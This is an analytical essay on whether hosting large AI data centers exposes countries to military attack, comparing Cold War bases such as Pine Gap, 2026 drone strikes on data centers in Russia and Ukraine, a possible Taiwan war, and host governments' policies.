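A secret 1980 assessment for the Australian cabinet, quoted by Richard Tanter in Pearls and Irritations' *Dangerous liaisons*, concluded that if a nuclear war escalated, Soviet attacks on the bases at Pine Gap, North West Cape and Nurrungar would probably follow. In June 1984 Prime Minister Bob Hawke told parliament that hosting the facilities brought "some degree of added risk of nuclear attack" (quoted in NZPA-AAP's *Aust. quiet on ‘nuclear casualty’*). His foreign minister, Bill Hayden, said the same day that some of them might be "very high priority nuclear targets", according to Hawke (1984), in *Transcript, Press Conference, Parliament House, 6 June 1984*. Tanter is therefore wrong to write that no government in office has ever publicly conceded the danger. His claim that governments never seriously explained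 the likely effects to people living nearby is better supported.

Hawke argued that the risk of hosting the bases was worth taking because early warning and arms-control monitoring made nuclear war less likely, and such a war would hurt Australia even without the bases. His argument is stronger the greater that harm would be. If, to use invented numbers, a nuclear war would do Australia 100 units of harm without the bases and 125 with them, hosting makes Australia safer if it reduces the chance of war by more than 20 percent. If the war would do only 10 units of harm without the bases and 35 with them, hosting would have to reduce the chance by more than 71 percent. The 1980 assessment treated the wider effects on Australia as fairly minor, which makes Hawke's case harder to defend.

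Australia got a lot in return for hosting the American bases at Pine Gap and Nurrungar. Beazley writes that Australians worked on every shift at both bases and ran two of the four shifts, and that Canberra was regularly briefed on the bases' part in American nuclear war plans. The United States also let Australia withdraw from testing a new American missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Australia, U.S. Extend Military Base Agreement Another 10 Years* reported that the two governments extended the agreements for ten years in 1988, and that Hawke still acknowledged the danger. Governments that host commercial data centers rarely have such access, because the operator is a private company that has to protect its other customers' secrets.

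Paul Dibb, a former senior defence official, gives the most direct evidence that Pine Gap was a Soviet target. He writes in *Will China target Australia and how would Australia respond?* (The Strategist, 2023) that his hosts in Moscow made this clear to him in the late 1970s. They may have wanted to frighten Australia, but Soviet intelligence had also bought secrets about the base from two American spies.

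Dibb expects Pine Gap to be China's most urgent nuclear target in Australia. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute argues that China would spare it because of its role in nuclear deterrence. He thinks China would prioritize the Tindal air base, which is to host American B-52 bombers. Dibb replies that a B-52 from Tindal would need about five hours to reach southern China, while Pine Gap would reveal a Chinese launch at once. Even a large AI training site would rank well below both by this standard, because stopping it would change little in the first hours of a war.

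Pine Gap is also said to make war less likely, which an ordinary data center would do only if the silicon shield works. A data center may be much closer to people than Pine Gap is. In 1983 the strategist Desmond Ball calculated that a one-megaton explosion above Pine Gap would cause no blast casualties in Alice Springs, about 18 kilometers away. The town has since gained some 10,000 people and spread toward the base, and Tanter considers Ball's estimate obsolete.

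### Ukraine's data abroad and data centers at war

Early in its 2022 invasion, Russia fired a cruise missile at the Ukrainian government's data center. By then Ukraine was moving its data to commercial clouds in other European countries, and Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* credits the move with keeping the government and armed forces working.

Data centers in Russia and Ukraine have fared much worse, especially in 2026. In February, Ukraine said it had hit one in occupied territory, according to Ukrinform's *Unmanned Systems Forces strike power substation, airfield, data center in occupied territories*. In July, a Russian strike damaged a major data center in Kyiv and forced several internet providers to suspend some or all of their services, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. From mid-September, Russia attacked more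 of Ukraine's digital infrastructure.

Ukraine answered in October with strikes on data centers run by Sber, Russia's largest bank, and Yandex, its largest search company. According to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), the drone maker Fire Point said its drones had disabled several modules of Yandex's biggest site, which has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Fire Point has an obvious interest in the claim, but The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) also describes the attacks as a setback for a Russian AI industry that was already short of chips and electricity. Losing even a site that is small by American standards can matter a great deal to a country that struggles to replace it.

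As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a Russian missile or drone hitting a data center that stores Ukrainian government data in another European country. Russia was willing to attack the government's servers in Ukraine, and its missiles can reach Warsaw or Frankfurt, so the location of the data seems to have mattered more than the data itself.

NATO membership is one likely reason Russia has not bombed data centers in Poland or Germany, since an open strike on either country could start a war with the whole alliance. It is probably not the only reason. Ireland is outside NATO and has some of Europe's largest Amazon and Microsoft sites, and Russia has not bombed those either. Ukraine's data is also spread over several clouds, so destroying one building would achieve little, and Russia may not know which buildings to hit. The arson attacks on Starlink equipment show that NATO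 membership doesn't stop covert sabotage.

Unlike the European hosts, the Gulf hosts have no defense treaty, and the United States, their patron, was already bombing their adversary when the attacks began. The United States is not openly at war with Russia. Because the two groups differ in both respects, comparing them is not enough to determine how much of Europe's safety comes from the treaty and how much from American forces staying out of the fighting.

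Belarus and Kazakhstan may soon provide a better comparison. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* reports that Russian companies began looking for backup sites in both countries after the October strikes. Belarus let Russia use its territory for the 2022 invasion, while Kazakhstan has stayed out of the war. If both end up running important Russian workloads and Ukraine attacks only those in Belarus, that would suggest a host's part in the war affects its risk more than the computing it hosts.

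### A war over Taiwan

Chinese military writing treats modern war as a contest between systems. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study of that writing describes a preference for paralyzing an enemy over destroying its forces one by one. Chinese planners would attack the enemy's information links, along with the command centers, sensors and other nodes its operations depend on. A commercial data center could fit this description if American forces relied on it. But the doctrine developed before anyone built gigawatt AI campuses, and it mostly concerns military networks.

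China would first have to decide whether to attack Japan at all. Holding back might keep Japan out of the war and make it harder for American aircraft to operate from Japanese bases. A first strike on a data center in Osaka would therefore make little sense, since it would bring Japan into the war without damaging the aircraft.

If China attacked Japan, it would strike air bases first. In war games that CSIS published in 2023, most of the American and Japanese aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground. Ports, fuel stores, radars and command posts would follow, because damage to them would affect the battle within days. Most AI inference can move to data centers elsewhere, and losing a training run would not affect the fighting for months.

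If R fell from 80 to 20, as in the earlier wartime examples, attacking the treaty ally would bring a net gain of 19 if the ally hosted the data center and 9 if it didn't, so the data center would have little to do with the decision to attack.

In a longer war, data centers could become a higher priority for attack. If the fighting stopped Taiwan's chip factories, nobody could quickly replace the chips in a destroyed site, so China would have more reason to hit the largest clusters once it had dealt with the military bases. It might prefer to attack the power lines and internet cables that serve them, since that would also hurt the rest of the host country.

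South Korea might escape Chinese missiles for longer, because Beijing would want to keep the country neutral and attacking a data center would work against that. The bigger danger is that North Korea would use the crisis to start its own war, which would expose the data centers around Seoul along with everything else there.

American commanders would probably not use scarce interceptors to protect a data center at the start of a war. At the cost per megawatt estimated for the Abu Dhabi site, a 100-megawatt AI data center would cost about $3.8 billion, roughly the price of 40 modern fighter jets. Unlike the servers, the jets would help decide whether the United States could keep fighting from Japan. Interceptors are also slow to replace. American forces reportedly fired about 150 THAAD interceptors during the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, around a quarter of the total the Pentagon had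 bought. A data center near a defended air base might get some protection by accident, but it would also be closer to the missiles that got through.

Distance gives Australia's data centers some protection. China's DF-26 missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometers, and Dibb puts the Tindal air base in northern Australia more than 4,500 kilometers from military targets in southern China. Sydney and Melbourne are much farther. But Chinese submarines and bombers could come closer. Hu Xijin, then editor of China's state-run Global Times, once threatened long-range missile strikes on "military objectives" in Australia if it joined an American fight with China, Defence Connect reported. Australia is acquiring more such objectives. *PERFORMING FEALTY IN A NUCLEAR ALLIANCE* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) describes plans to base American submarines and B-52s there.

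If the Pentagon rented computing power in Johor, Malaysia, during the war, China would have a legal grievance and a target with almost no air defense. China would also have gentler options, because it is Malaysia's largest trading partner and could demand that the government shut out the American customer. Bombing a neutral country instead would alarm the rest of Southeast Asia just when China needed those countries to stay out of the war.

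### What host governments have said and planned

Most host governments treat data centers as a question of electricity, land or ordinary resilience. Australia plans what it calls the world's first national rules for large AI data centers. The rules would require operators to put as much power into the grid as they take out, and would protect water supplies and housing land, according to The Nightly's *Prime Minister Anthony Albanese’s power play pulls plug on states*. The announced rules don't mention missiles or military customers.

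Australia is more careful with its own secrets, and is paying for a top-secret government cloud in new buildings at undisclosed locations. The Lowy Institute objects that secrecy cannot replace resilience, because satellites can spot the cooling units and generators. The institute also wants the government to find out which defence and intelligence work depends on foreign-owned sites.

Britain classified data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, mainly to improve its response to cyberattacks and outages. Japan subsidizes data centers outside Tokyo and Osaka, largely because of earthquakes, though spreading them out would also help in a war. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. The permits address US concerns about smuggling but don't protect data centers from an attack.

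Governments whose data centers have been attacked have gone furthest to protect them. The UAE, for example, plans to protect its AI campus. In Russia, a decree President Putin signed in late August 2026 lets the state temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it, including from drones. Russian operators expect the extra protection to raise their costs, and The Record cites a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft admits that many such defenses can't guarantee safety from explosions or debris.
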